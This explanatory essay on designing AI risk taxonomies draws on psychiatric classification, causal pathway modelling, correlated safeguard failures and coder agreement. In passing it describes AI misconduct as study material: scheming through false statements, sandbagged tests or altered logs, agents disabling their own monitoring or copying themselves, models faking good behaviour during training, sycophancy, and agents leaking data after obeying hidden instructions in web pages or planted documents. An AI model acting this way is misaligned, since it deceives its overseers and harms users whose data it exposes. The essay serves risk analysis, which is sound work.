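A taxonomy can define a class by a cluster of features when a single defining feature is hard to find. Whether an agent had a filter makes a good axis because everyone can agree on what a filter is, but sycophancy is harder to define. One chatbot drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects, another praises a dull poem, and a third approves of a plan to quit a job and live on lottery winnings. Most people would call all three sycophantic, but it is difficult to name one observable thing that all three did.

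A class is **monothetic** if all its members share a set of features that are necessary and sufficient for membership. Agents without a filter form a monothetic class. A cluster is a **polythetic** class, for which the philosopher Morton Beckner gave three conditions in 1959. Hjørland (2006), in *Monothetic / polythetic classification*, reproduces them:

- Each member has a large but unspecified number of the features on some list.
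- Each feature on the list belongs to a large number of the members.
- No feature belongs to every member.

Four invented chatbots meet all three conditions:

| Chatbot | Drops correct answers when users object | Echoes users' political opinions | Praises weak work | Approves reckless plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
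| D | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Beckner left the number of features open, but coders need a threshold, such as "at least three of the four". The threshold also determines how much members must have in common. If a rule requires at least k of n features, any two members share at least 2k − n of them. Two chatbots that meet a "three of four" rule therefore share at least two features, while two that meet a "two of four" rule may share none.

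Clusters suit concepts that people can recognise in examples before they can define them. "Loss of control" might cover an agent that copies itself to another server, an agent that switches off its own monitoring, and a group of trading programs that nobody can stop in time. "Scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims from the people who oversee it, might involve false statements, deliberately poor test results or altered logs. These all share a hidden aim, but nobody can observe it directly, so anyone classifying cases has to rely on signs like these.

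The signs need careful definitions too. *BASIL* (2025), which proposes a way to measure sycophancy, describes it as excessive ingratiation or flattery, but coders would disagree about what is excessive. It also points out that a model that changes its answer after an objection may be responding sensibly to new evidence. A better sign to list is therefore "drops a correct answer although the user has given no new evidence". If a single observable feature is enough to define a category, the designer should use it instead of a cluster, because coders can apply it more easily.

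### What psychiatrists learned from symptom lists

Psychiatrists have defined disorders by clusters of symptoms for more than 40 years and have tested how well this works. The first two editions of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, classified disorders by their presumed causes. For example, the 1952 edition included "depressive reaction", a name that implied a response to stress. Doctors often disagreed about diagnoses. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes a 1970 study which found that London doctors would have diagnosed manic-depressive illness in many of the patients whom New York doctors considered schizophrenic.

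The third edition, DSM-III (1980), replaced the presumed causes with explicit lists of symptoms. The psychiatrist Gerald Klerman, quoted in *Nosologomania*, still thought doctors should ideally classify by cause, and saw the lists as a strategy for disorders whose causes were unknown. Surís and colleagues give two reasons for leaving causes out of the definitions. A wrong assumption about the cause can lead to the wrong treatment, and a definition that assumes no cause lets researchers test rival explanations. If "depressive reaction" is defined as a response to stress, researchers can't test whether stress causes it.

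Agreement between doctors improved at first. Researchers often measure it with kappa, which is 0 if doctors agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) compares the main studies. For schizophrenia, kappa was 0.57 before DSM-III and 0.81 in DSM-III's own trials. But in the trials of DSM-5, which also uses explicit criteria, it was 0.46 for schizophrenia and only 0.28 for depression.

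Boberg and colleagues also asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases under the World Health Organization's system, which has explicit criteria too. Two doctors gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, and experience made no significant difference. Explicit criteria probably improve agreement but don't guarantee it.

Nor do they guarantee that patients with the same diagnosis are alike. A diagnosis of a depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms, including depressed mood or loss of interest. There are 256 ways to have five or more of the nine. In 29 of these the patient has neither depressed mood nor loss of interest, which leaves 227:

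[C(9,5) + C(9,6) + C(9,7) + C(9,8) + C(9,9)] − [C(7,5) + C(7,6) + C(7,7)] = 256 − 29 = 227

Most of these combinations occur in practice. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried, 2021) cites a study that found 170 of them among 1,566 patients. By the formula above, any two patients must share at least one of the nine symptoms (2 × 5 − 9 = 1). But if that symptom is disturbed sleep, one patient may have insomnia while the other sleeps too much.

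One illness can affect people differently, so different symptoms don't prove different causes. A symptom count gives no reason to expect a single cause, but a psychiatric syndrome can still turn out to have one. *The third wave of biological psychiatry* gives the example of progressive paralysis, which is caused by syphilis.

Requiring more features doesn't necessarily make the cases in a group more alike. The DSM has a "melancholic" subgroup of depression, which requires extra symptoms and is supposed to be more uniform. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues counted 646 different symptom combinations among 1,053 melancholic patients and 891 among 1,443 other depressed patients. The subgroup was about as varied as the rest, with 0.61 combinations per patient compared with 0.62. Adding ten more signs to a checklist for scheming could easily leave the cases just as varied.

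### What could hold a cluster together

A cluster supports causal analysis if some mechanism makes its features occur together. In *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2010) call a diagnosis of this sort a "mechanistic property cluster", in which a network of causes keeps producing the features together. They contrast it with a "practical kind", a class that people find useful whether or not its members share a causal process. They think the DSM implicitly treats disorders as practical kinds.

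The second idea comes from the philosopher Richard Boyd, who applied it to biological species. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, because it shares the ancestry and development that give most tigers their stripes. If a mechanism like this produces a cluster's features, an intervention on it that works for one member should work for others. In a merely practical kind, success with one member is weak evidence that the intervention will work for the next, and acting on the class may be an ambiguous manipulation, like changing total cholesterol.

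The shared mechanism can come after the first cause in the chain. In *The autism puzzle*, Verhoeff (2013) explains that researchers have linked autism to perhaps a couple of hundred genes or more, and that even the most common mutations occur in just over 1% of autistic children. Some researchers suspect that these genes all disturb the same process of brain development. If they are right, autism is one class when grouped by that process but hundreds of classes when grouped by gene. Whether the cluster is fit for causal analysis would then depend on where in the chain someone plans to intervene.

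Kendler and colleagues concede that nobody is close to identifying such mechanisms for most psychiatric disorders. Verhoeff adds that identifying a mechanism isn't enough to decide which behaviour counts as a disorder, because that depends partly on social norms. Similarly, even if engineers discover why a chatbot agrees with its users, somebody still has to decide how much agreement counts as sycophancy.

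J. P. Sutcliffe raised a more basic objection, which Hjørland summarises. Sutcliffe argued that the idea of a polythetic class is incoherent, because if its members have no property in common, it makes no sense to talk of a class or of membership.

The members do share the property of having at least three of the four features. This answers the logical complaint, but such properties are easy to make up. "At least two of red, heavy and made in 1970" also defines a class, and nobody would expect its members to respond alike to anything. Boyd's account gives a better answer, because the members share a mechanism even if they share no single visible feature. But this answer requires evidence of the mechanism. Without it, Sutcliffe's objection is a good reason not to treat the cluster as a cause.

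### AI schemes modelled on medicine

*A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed treating harmful AI behaviour as a psychological disorder and compiling an AI counterpart to the DSM. This manual would contain disorders that researchers had verified by experiment, such as addiction in systems that learn from rewards. Later schemes have mostly listed disorders before testing them experimentally.

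*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by the AI researchers Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, is the longest of these lists, with 32 dysfunctions ranging from invented answers to a complete break with human values. Live Science reports that Watson and Hessami arrived at them by analogy with human psychology. They also assessed each one's likelihood and possible effects, according to Dataconomy (2025). The scheme is a conceptual framework, and its analogies can suggest mechanisms but can't establish them. A chatbot that invents a court case may behave like a patient who invents a memory, but the causes could be entirely different.

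*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) follows the DSM more closely. It separates a model's "Core" (its weights, the numbers set by training) from its "Shell" (its instructions and surroundings). It defines five syndromes, each with required features, supporting features and exclusions. Jeong writes that this structure ensures that two people who examine the same data will reach the same diagnosis. Experience in psychiatry suggests that such criteria don't guarantee agreement, and Jeong had applied them to only one case report.

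That case concerned Mistral 7B, a small language model whose survival rate in a simulated struggle for resources ranged from 15% to 95%, depending on its assigned persona. Jeong first diagnosed a disorder, then reclassified the result as a trait, because a stress test shows what a model can do, not what it does in normal use. Yet the case remains the standard example of "Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome". The standard example of another syndrome, extreme rigidity, is a model whose rigidity Jeong considers functional. So by Jeong's own account, the standard examples of two of the five syndromes aren't disorders. Jeong also calls the paper's treatment framework "entirely theoretical", which means it offers no interventions that could test whether a syndrome has one mechanism.

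The sequel, *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), makes the stronger claim that it sorts its 20 cases by mechanism instead of symptom. The aim is sound, since two models may invent facts for different reasons. But one of the five categories, "Stress, Methodology, and Boundary Conditions", is openly a collection of edge cases and lessons about method, with no common mechanism to test.

Jeong attributes the seven cases in the largest category to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training that rewards answers people rate highly. Five of the seven come from one AI agent, Hazel_OC, that reported on its own behaviour. In one case, it received 312 instructions in 30 days, 76 of them ambiguous, and never asked for clarification. It interpreted only 54% of the ambiguous ones correctly. Jeong's explanation is that RLHF teaches models that asking questions looks incompetent.

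The intervention in this case was an explicit instruction to the agent to ask for clarification. No work had to be redone in the ten days that followed, but this is weak evidence even that the instruction worked. The agent reported that misunderstandings had caused rework about seven times in 30 days, or two to three times every ten days. If such mistakes occur independently and at a steady rate, ten days without one would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

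The trial also provides no evidence about RLHF, because it changed the agent's instructions but not its training. Researchers could test the proposed mechanism by comparing a model before and after RLHF. Jeong plans such a comparison, but for a different behaviour, cooperation in games. Jeong also admits that four of Hazel_OC's conditions could be aspects of one profile. Observing more agents would show whether the four conditions can occur separately.

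### The one controlled experiment

Jeong rates only one of the 20 cases as a controlled experiment. In it, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, played a repeated game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each player gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. In ten matches, neither copy had special instructions. In ten others, one copy was told to "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other to play a careful defence and never lose.

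Without the instructions, both copies cooperated in about 95% of rounds. With them, the cooperation rate fell to about 20%, although neither instruction mentioned defecting. Jeong calls this "Shell-Induced Behavioral Override" and measures its strength with an index from 0 to 1. Jeong also tried other games. Poker, for which the index combines several measures, scored 0.65. The rest each used one measure:

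| Game | Measure | Without instructions | With instructions | Change in points | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate or defect | Cooperation rate | 95% | 20% | 75 | 0.75 |
| Avalon (hidden traitors) | How far into the game the first sabotage came | 38% | 60% | 22 | 0.58 |
| Codenames (word clues) | Clues that linked three or more words | 54% | 76% | 22 | 0.35 |
| Chess | Drawn games | 56% | 80% | 24 | 0.10 |

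Jeong concludes that instructions have less influence in games with more possible moves and in games the model already knows well. Jeong acknowledges that the index values aren't comparable between games but considers their order robust. The raw changes give little support for that. The raw change was slightly larger in chess than in Avalon or Codenames, yet chess has the lowest index, so the order of these three comes from how Jeong rescaled the figures.

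The first game is still an intervention with a large effect, and it shows that competitive instructions can reverse a model's usual behaviour. But it is one of four cases in the category, which covers instructions that override a model's own tendencies. In another, a merchant persona reduced the share of Mistral 7B's remarks about governance from 16.8% to 15.7%. Nothing in the experiment connects that small shift to the collapse in cooperation. To connect them, someone would have to find what allows instructions to override a model's habits, change it, and check whether all four behaviours change too. It is also possible that the "condition" is just ordinary obedience, and that a model told to win competes because it was told to.

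None of the three schemes has therefore shown by intervention that one of its clusters has a single mechanism.

### An intervention that divided a cluster

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), working outside the medical tradition, ran this kind of test on sycophancy in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They compared excessive agreement, excessive praise and genuine agreement. For each behaviour, they subtracted a model's average internal activity without the behaviour from its average activity with it. This gave them a direction along which they could push the model's activity to make the behaviour stronger or weaker. They could change each behaviour without affecting the other two, and this held across several model families and sizes.

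Weakening the agreement did not also weaken the praise, which suggests that the two kinds of sycophancy come from different internal mechanisms. This is a problem for Jeong's "Sycophancy-to-Subterfuge Spectrum Disorder", which puts all kinds of user-pleasing behaviour on a single scale that ends in deception. There may also be more than two kinds, and *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tries to split excessive agreement into further subtypes.

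The two behaviours could still have a common origin in training. A reward signal based on users' ratings might encourage both agreement and praise, even though the model produces them through separate internal mechanisms. As with autism, the number of classes would depend on the level of analysis. An engineer who adjusts a model's internal activity needs two classes, while one who chooses the reward signals may need only one.

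### From cluster to cause

A taxonomy builder can start with a cluster and work towards a cause in five steps.

1. **Collect.** Gather cases from several models and several observers, so that the cluster doesn't just describe one agent's habits. Include ordinary cases too. Record each feature separately, because a coder who writes only "sycophantic" makes it impossible to regroup the cases later.
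2. **Group.** Set a threshold and check that the features really go together. If 30% of all chatbots overpraise and 30% drop correct answers, chance alone would give 9% that do both. A figure of 25% would suggest a connection, though not what it is. Give the cluster a name that doesn't assume a cause: "agrees too readily" is safer than "RLHF artefact".
3. **Propose a mechanism.** Say what somebody could change and which features should then disappear. Name at least one rival explanation that predicts something different.
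4. **Intervene.** Change the proposed mechanism and nothing else, in several members of the cluster, and measure every feature on the list. Restoring an old version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, changes too much at once.
5. **Split or keep.** If all the features weaken in all the members, keep the class and add the mechanism to its definition. If only some features or some members respond, split the class along that line. If nothing changes, try another mechanism, and in the meantime use the cluster only for finding and counting cases.

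Suppose the developers of chatbots A to D each retrain their model without the reward signal from users' ratings. The chatbots stop echoing opinions, dropping correct answers and approving reckless plans, but A, C and D still praise weak work. The builder should move the praise into its own class and look for another cause, perhaps instructions that tell the chatbot to be encouraging. The other three features can stay together. Chatbot A had only two of them, which is below the old threshold of three, but it belongs in the class because it responded to the same change as the others.

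## Linking classes into pathways from source to harm

Well-made classes supply the variables of a causal analysis, but the analyst still has to work out which variables affect which others. Suppose the caretaker of the flats records each night whether there is ice on the step, whether the lamp above it is dead, and whether anyone falls, and finds that all three tend to occur together. Perhaps tenants slip on the ice and also miss the step in the dark, so both the ice and the dead lamp cause falls. Or perhaps cold nights freeze the step and also drain the lamp's battery, and the darkness has no effect on falls. The classes are the same in both cases, but a new battery would prevent falls only in the first.

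Analysts draw such claims as arrows. An arrow from "dead lamp" to "fall" means that mending the lamp would change how often people fall. A **pathway** is a series of these arrows from a risk source to a harm. The bow-tie diagrams that banks use are short pathways. Longer pathways divide the route into more steps, which gives people more places to look for a way to interrupt it.

### Six catastrophic risks, described and mapped

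Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, analyses six risks twice, once by their characteristics and once by their pathways, so readers can compare what each approach offers. The characteristics come from seven dimensions, and Chin attaches safeguards to their values:

| Dimension | Values | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Customer identity checks for intentional harm; analysis of past failures for unintentional harm |
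| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | AI systems that don't act on their own |
| Polarity | One AI agent, or several interacting | Maps of how agents interact |
| Linearity | A direct causal chain, or one with loops and cascades | Traditional risk management for direct chains; systems methods for the rest |
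| Reach | Harm stays with those involved in the activity, or spreads to others | Impact assessments |
| Order | A first effect, or a consequence of an earlier one | Evaluation in real-world use |

Chin then maps each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence, and looks for safeguards along the way:

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | A model with relevant capabilities | Somebody releases a harmful agent | Mass injury and death | Limits on capabilities; for biological attacks, measures against a pandemic |
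| Cyberattack | A model with offensive capabilities | Somebody, or an AI, carries out an attack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains | Limits on capabilities; better defences; limiting the damage |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI builds weapons | Human extinction | Mainly halting development in time |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy | Managing AI's spread through society; meeting people's economic needs |
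| Environmental damage | Energy-intensive data centres | More use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm | Efficient data centres; clean energy; carbon removal |
| Geopolitical conflict | Unstable relations between countries | Almost any trigger | War | Managing those relations |

The dimensions barely distinguish the first two risks, weapons attacks and cyberattacks. Chin classes both as intentional, competent, single-agent, linear, internalised (confined to those involved) and first-order. The only difference is that humans carry out the weapons attacks, while humans or AI could carry out the cyberattacks. Someone using the dimensions to choose safeguards would therefore choose nearly the same ones for both, but the pathways show that preparing for a pandemic would help only with the weapons attacks.

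One advantage of the dimensions is that their safeguards can be reused for new risks. For example, a company can apply identity checks to a new kind of misuse before anyone has mapped how it leads to harm. A pathway covers only one scenario, and Chin doesn't claim that the six examples show all the ways these risks could unfold.

Some of the values are doubtful, though. Chin calls the harm from weapons attacks "internalised", although most victims of an epidemic would have had no part in the activity that caused it. For gradual loss of control, the paper's text and summary table give different values for two of the seven dimensions, competency and order.

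The pathways involve judgement too. Chin admits to "some subjectivity" in deciding which risk source to call the hazard, and chooses the model's capabilities where possible because they can do good or harm and AI companies already test for them. This choice makes limiting the model look like the natural first safeguard, whereas policing would look more natural if the attacker's intent were the hazard. Removing either source would break the pathway, so a taxonomy should record both.

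### Putting numbers on a pathway

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps and estimates how likely each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI systems. The paper's taxonomy has four categories of "aspects". Three cover possible sources of harm: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its "affordances", such as the tools and access it has. The fourth, "impact domains", covers the people, institutions and ecosystems that could be harmed.

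Assessors imagine one aspect at a time at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed, as in a thought experiment about an intervention. They consider harm that the AI might do by performing well and by performing badly. Then they trace pathways forwards from sources and backwards from harms. In one example, an AI assistant can add outside documents to its reference library. Somebody plants a misleading document, and the assistant stores it and later acts on it, which exposes confidential data to a stranger.

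The method lists "propagation operators" to describe how risks spread between steps. Some are mechanisms, such as small harms accumulating into a large one. But the list also includes "targeted misuse", which is an actor's intent, and "malfunction", which is an event, so it mixes stages that the rest of the method keeps separate.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance of meeting a web page with hidden instructions this year. If it meets one, it has a 20% chance of following the instructions, and if it follows them, a 50% chance of leaking data. With a vertical bar for "given that":

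P(leak) = P(meets) × P(follows | meets) × P(leaks | follows) = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01

Of 10,000 such agents, 1,000 encounter a malicious page, 200 follow its instructions and 100 leak. A filter that cut the probability of following the instructions from 0.2 to 0.05 would reduce the leaks to 25. Blocking three-quarters of the malicious pages would have the same effect, so the company can choose whichever is cheaper.

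Small errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of the three probabilities could be half or double its estimate, the 100 leaks could be anywhere from about 13 to 800. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to choose from nine broad bands of likelihood and six of severity, and to write down their evidence and assumptions. They accept that assessors may reach different results.

The method deliberately lets aspects overlap so that assessors miss less. The final report avoids double counting by showing the highest risk level found for each group of aspects instead of a total. However, a system with ten dangerous pathways can then get the same headline score as a system with one. A separate table partly addresses this by counting the scenarios at each level.

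*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Wisakanto co-wrote, reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what such methods still lack. Researchers haven't agreed on which kind of diagram suits which risk, so two teams that model the same scenario may struggle to compare their results. Most models also cover only some of the possible scenarios, so their totals are lower bounds. The 1% above, for example, leaves out every other way an agent could leak data.

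No one can check predictions of catastrophes against outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Researchers can test parts of a risk model, for instance by measuring how much an AI system helps novices with a task. Two models may also give different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a model can be good enough for choosing safeguards even if it isn't good enough for deciding whether a system is safe.

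### When safeguards share a cause

The multiplication works only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose a company protects its agents with a filter and a monitor, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. But suppose they run on the same computers, which are overloaded 10% of the time:

| Computers | Share of attacks | Each safeguard fails | Both fail |
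|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Overloaded | 10% | 55% | 30.25% |
| Overall | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the problem. But when the filter fails, the computers are more likely than not to be overloaded, and the monitor then fails 32.5% of the time. The correct calculation is 0.1 × 0.325 = 3.25%. In general, if two safeguards each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation r:

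P(both fail) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Although r is only 0.25, it more than triples the rate at which both safeguards fail. If a third safeguard were added on the same computers, all three would fail together at a rate of about 1.7%, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent. Preventing the overload would cut the rate for the original two to 0.25%. The overload therefore needs its own class, with an arrow to each safeguard, because a taxonomy with only "filter failure" and "monitor failure" would omit the most effective remedy.

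*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the combined protection from several safeguards can depend on whether they fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. The paper then considers which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven techniques for making AI systems safe. Three techniques share almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned early to fake good behaviour. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of measured failure rates.

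Researchers have measured how strongly AI models' errors correlate, which matters if a company uses one model to check another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting differs from catching attacks, but if two safeguards' failures were correlated at 0.77, and each failed 10% of the time, both would fail together about 8% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models that were more accurate, and between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. Replacing a checker with a more accurate model could therefore make it less independent of the model it checks.

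According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume independence, although this is "rarely justified". One reason they do so is that accounting for correlations takes a lot of work. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45.

### Loops, and harm without a failed part

Some causes affect each other in a loop, so they can't be arranged in a line. Suppose the caretaker salts the step when tenants complain about ice. The salt works, the complaints stop, and the caretaker stops salting until the ice and the complaints return. Standard Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to the arrows in a diagram, can't contain such a loop. An analyst can avoid the loop by making separate entries for Monday's complaints, Tuesday's salting and so on, but each new entry adds more probabilities to estimate.

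Loops can also amplify a small disturbance. Chin uses the Flash Crash of 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. One large sell order set trading programs reacting to one another, and American share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded, all in under half an hour. If every $100 of sales prompts another $50, which prompts another $25, and so on, an initial sale of $100 leads to total sales of $200. If every $100 prompts another $90, the total is $1,000. In general, if each sale prompts further sales worth a fraction g of its value, the total is the original sale multiplied by 1 / (1 − g), as long as g is below 1. An analyst who followed the chain for only one round would estimate $150 and $190, and miss most of the difference between the two cases.

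Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which Chin draws on, holds that we should expect disasters in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because minor problems can combine in ways nobody foresaw, even when every part seems to be working. Some writers call the resulting risks "structural".

Analysts use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for such accidents by examining how people and machines control a system. They first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and what information the controllers get back. On the icy steps, the caretaker is the controller, salting is the control action, and the weather forecast and the tenants' complaints are the feedback. The analysts ask whether each action could be dangerous if omitted, taken when it wasn't needed, taken at the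 wrong time or stopped too soon. If the caretaker always salts at eight and a tenant leaves at seven, the tenant may fall even though the forecast was right, the salt works and the caretaker was punctual. An analyst using a fault tree, which traces an accident back to failed parts, would find no failed part in this case.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an imagined AI company whose coding agents work on its own software. One danger they identified is that an order to stop an agent could come after the damage is done, for example if the warning waits in a queue or the company's approval procedure takes too long.

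They also used a related method, which studies how ordinary variations in people's work combine, and found a loop in which an agent writes code, the company adds it to its software, and the agent uses that software as a guide for its next task. Over time, any bias in the agent's work can spread into the tests that are supposed to catch it. They also identified company policies as a common cause, because the same policies govern the agents' permissions, the review of their code and the monitoring of their behaviour. If managers gradually relax those policies to get more work done, all the safeguards weaken together.

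These findings are possible problems to investigate, since Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and couldn't check whether any of them occur in practice. They rejected fault trees on theoretical grounds and didn't test one on the same case. They also expect other analysts to draw the controls differently. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) likewise found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. But STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so a company needs other evidence to decide which problem to fix first.

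A taxonomy can include what STPA finds if it lists mechanisms such as "control action came too late" and its form lets investigators record an event in which no part failed and link a later step back to an earlier one. Otherwise, an investigator who has to name a failure may blame the caretaker, even though the caretaker salted at eight as agreed.

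## Testing whether the taxonomy works

After defining the classes and linking them into pathways, a designer still has to test the taxonomy in three ways. The first test is whether people who didn't design the taxonomy can apply it consistently. The second is whether it has a place for cases its designer never saw. The third is whether its classes can be used to predict which intervention will prevent a harm. Consistency has to be tested first because the other two tests depend on it. For example, if coders can't agree on which leaks belong under "hidden instructions", nobody can tell whether filters prevent that kind of leak.

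### Can coders apply it?

Inter-rater agreement is how far independent coders put the same cases into the same classes. A raw percentage can mislead, because even coders who guess will agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals Pₑ and negative when it is lower.

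Suppose two coders classify 100 incidents by intent:

| | Coder B: unintentional | Coder B: intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: unintentional | 80 | 10 |
| Coder A: intentional | 10 | 0 |

The two coders agree on 80% of the cases, which is slightly less than expected by chance. Each marks 90% of cases as "unintentional", so chance alone would give agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. All the cases they agree on are ones both marked "unintentional".

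The same problem affects any axis on which nearly every case has the same value, such as timing in the AI Incident Database. Two coders who each marked 97% of incidents as "after deployment" would agree by chance on 94% of them, so even 97% raw agreement would give a kappa of only 0.48. A tester can include extra cases with the rare value and report agreement on each value separately.

Coders seem to find harms easier to classify than causes when they work from news reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. Two coders independently labelled a random 150 of them before discussing any. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. Researchers conventionally draw firm conclusions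 only above 0.80 and tentative ones from 0.67, so the failure labels only just meet the lower threshold.

One of the hardest boundaries was between breaking the norms of a setting, as when a chatbot discusses adult topics with 13-year-olds, and breaking regulations. These two classes contain 398 and 227 incidents, almost half of the total. The first is currently the largest class in the dataset, but the second would overtake it if 86 incidents moved from the first to the second. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat every finding about failures as provisional.

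Agreement on causes is higher in studies that use engineering records. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined 156 serious incidents at a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. They used system logs and the engineers' own post-mortems to sort the root causes into four classes. When they relabelled a random 31 incidents, kappa was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). They reported raw agreement of about 90%, but with four classes that allows a kappa of at most about 0.87, so the coders probably agreed on 29 of the 31. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) used issue reports about AI coding assistants. After training on 100 issues, two annotators matched the lead author's labels with kappas of 0.93 on 30 issues and 1.00 on 39.

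The likely reason is that a journalist can find out what happened to a child but not what went wrong inside a company. These studies don't isolate that reason, though, because the Microsoft engineers also knew the system well and chose from only four classes, and the annotators in the coding study had long training. A cleaner test would give the same coders the same incidents twice, first as news stories and then as engineering records.

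Agreement also depends on what the coders know. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) developed a taxonomy of AI security incidents that has since become the basis for an industry standard. Three of them tagged five incidents, and they disagreed most about harms, where two of them had much less background than the third. Their average agreement was 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags the coders share divided by the number of different tags they use. If one coder picks "attack" and "data leak" and another picks "attack" and "fraud", they share one tag out of three and score 0.33. The index doesn't correct for chance, so this 0.71 isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.71.

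Bieringer and colleagues also tried ChatGPT as a coder. Its agreement with the humans was only about 0.55, and they advised using language models just to support human annotators. Later studies found higher agreement. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) classified how companies and others respond to AI incidents. Kappa was 0.76 between two humans, but 0.84 and 0.88 between a language model and each of them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) found the same pattern on two topics, with kappas of 0.56 and 0.67 between humans and 0.69 and 0.81 between model and human, though from few pairs of labels. Language models can therefore apply some schemes about as consistently as people do, but they still can't recover a cause that the news story leaves out.

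No one has yet formally tested the two MIT taxonomies with outside coders, although other projects have used them to label thousands of incidents. The three coders for Slattery and colleagues were all authors and could discuss cases with the team, so their labels don't show what an outside coder with only the written definitions would choose.

### Agreement doesn't make a class causal

Agreement between coders shows that they understand a rule in the same way, even if the rule is useless for causal analysis. Coders who always picked the cause that came first in the alphabet, for example, would have a kappa of 1 (perfect agreement). Similarly, the DSM's explicit symptom lists initially improved agreement between psychiatrists without identifying what caused the disorders.

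*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines six classes of AI failures that monitoring often misses, using 50 incidents, 14 of which are composites that Bajaj constructed. Bajaj and an engineer separately labelled 20 incidents and agreed on all of them. The engineer saw only the definitions and the incident descriptions, which is a good design, but the sample is small. Coders who disagreed on one case in ten would still agree on all 20 about 12% of the time. Bajaj also discloses that the engineer had written a paper the study cites.

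Two of the 20 incidents involved legal advice or citations that an AI system had made up. According to Bajaj, the mechanism in both belonged under "Model Drift" and the consequence, legal liability, under "Safety & Compliance". Both coders chose "Safety & Compliance". That class is defined partly as creating legal or reputational risk, so it fails the check that a cause must be defined without the harm, even if coders agree on it. Elsewhere in the paper, Bajaj blames the lack of a step to verify citations before a lawyer filed them. "No verification of citations" would be a better class, because an investigator could look for it in law firms that never got into trouble.

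Rules for choosing one cause out of several can also raise agreement while losing causal information. Ranganathan and colleagues told coders to pick the cause that appears earliest in the incident summary. This rule is easy to follow, but it makes the chosen cause depend on how an engineer wrote the summary. Some of their "root causes" are also symptoms. Timeouts make up about 40% of the largest class, and a timeout only means that a request took too long.

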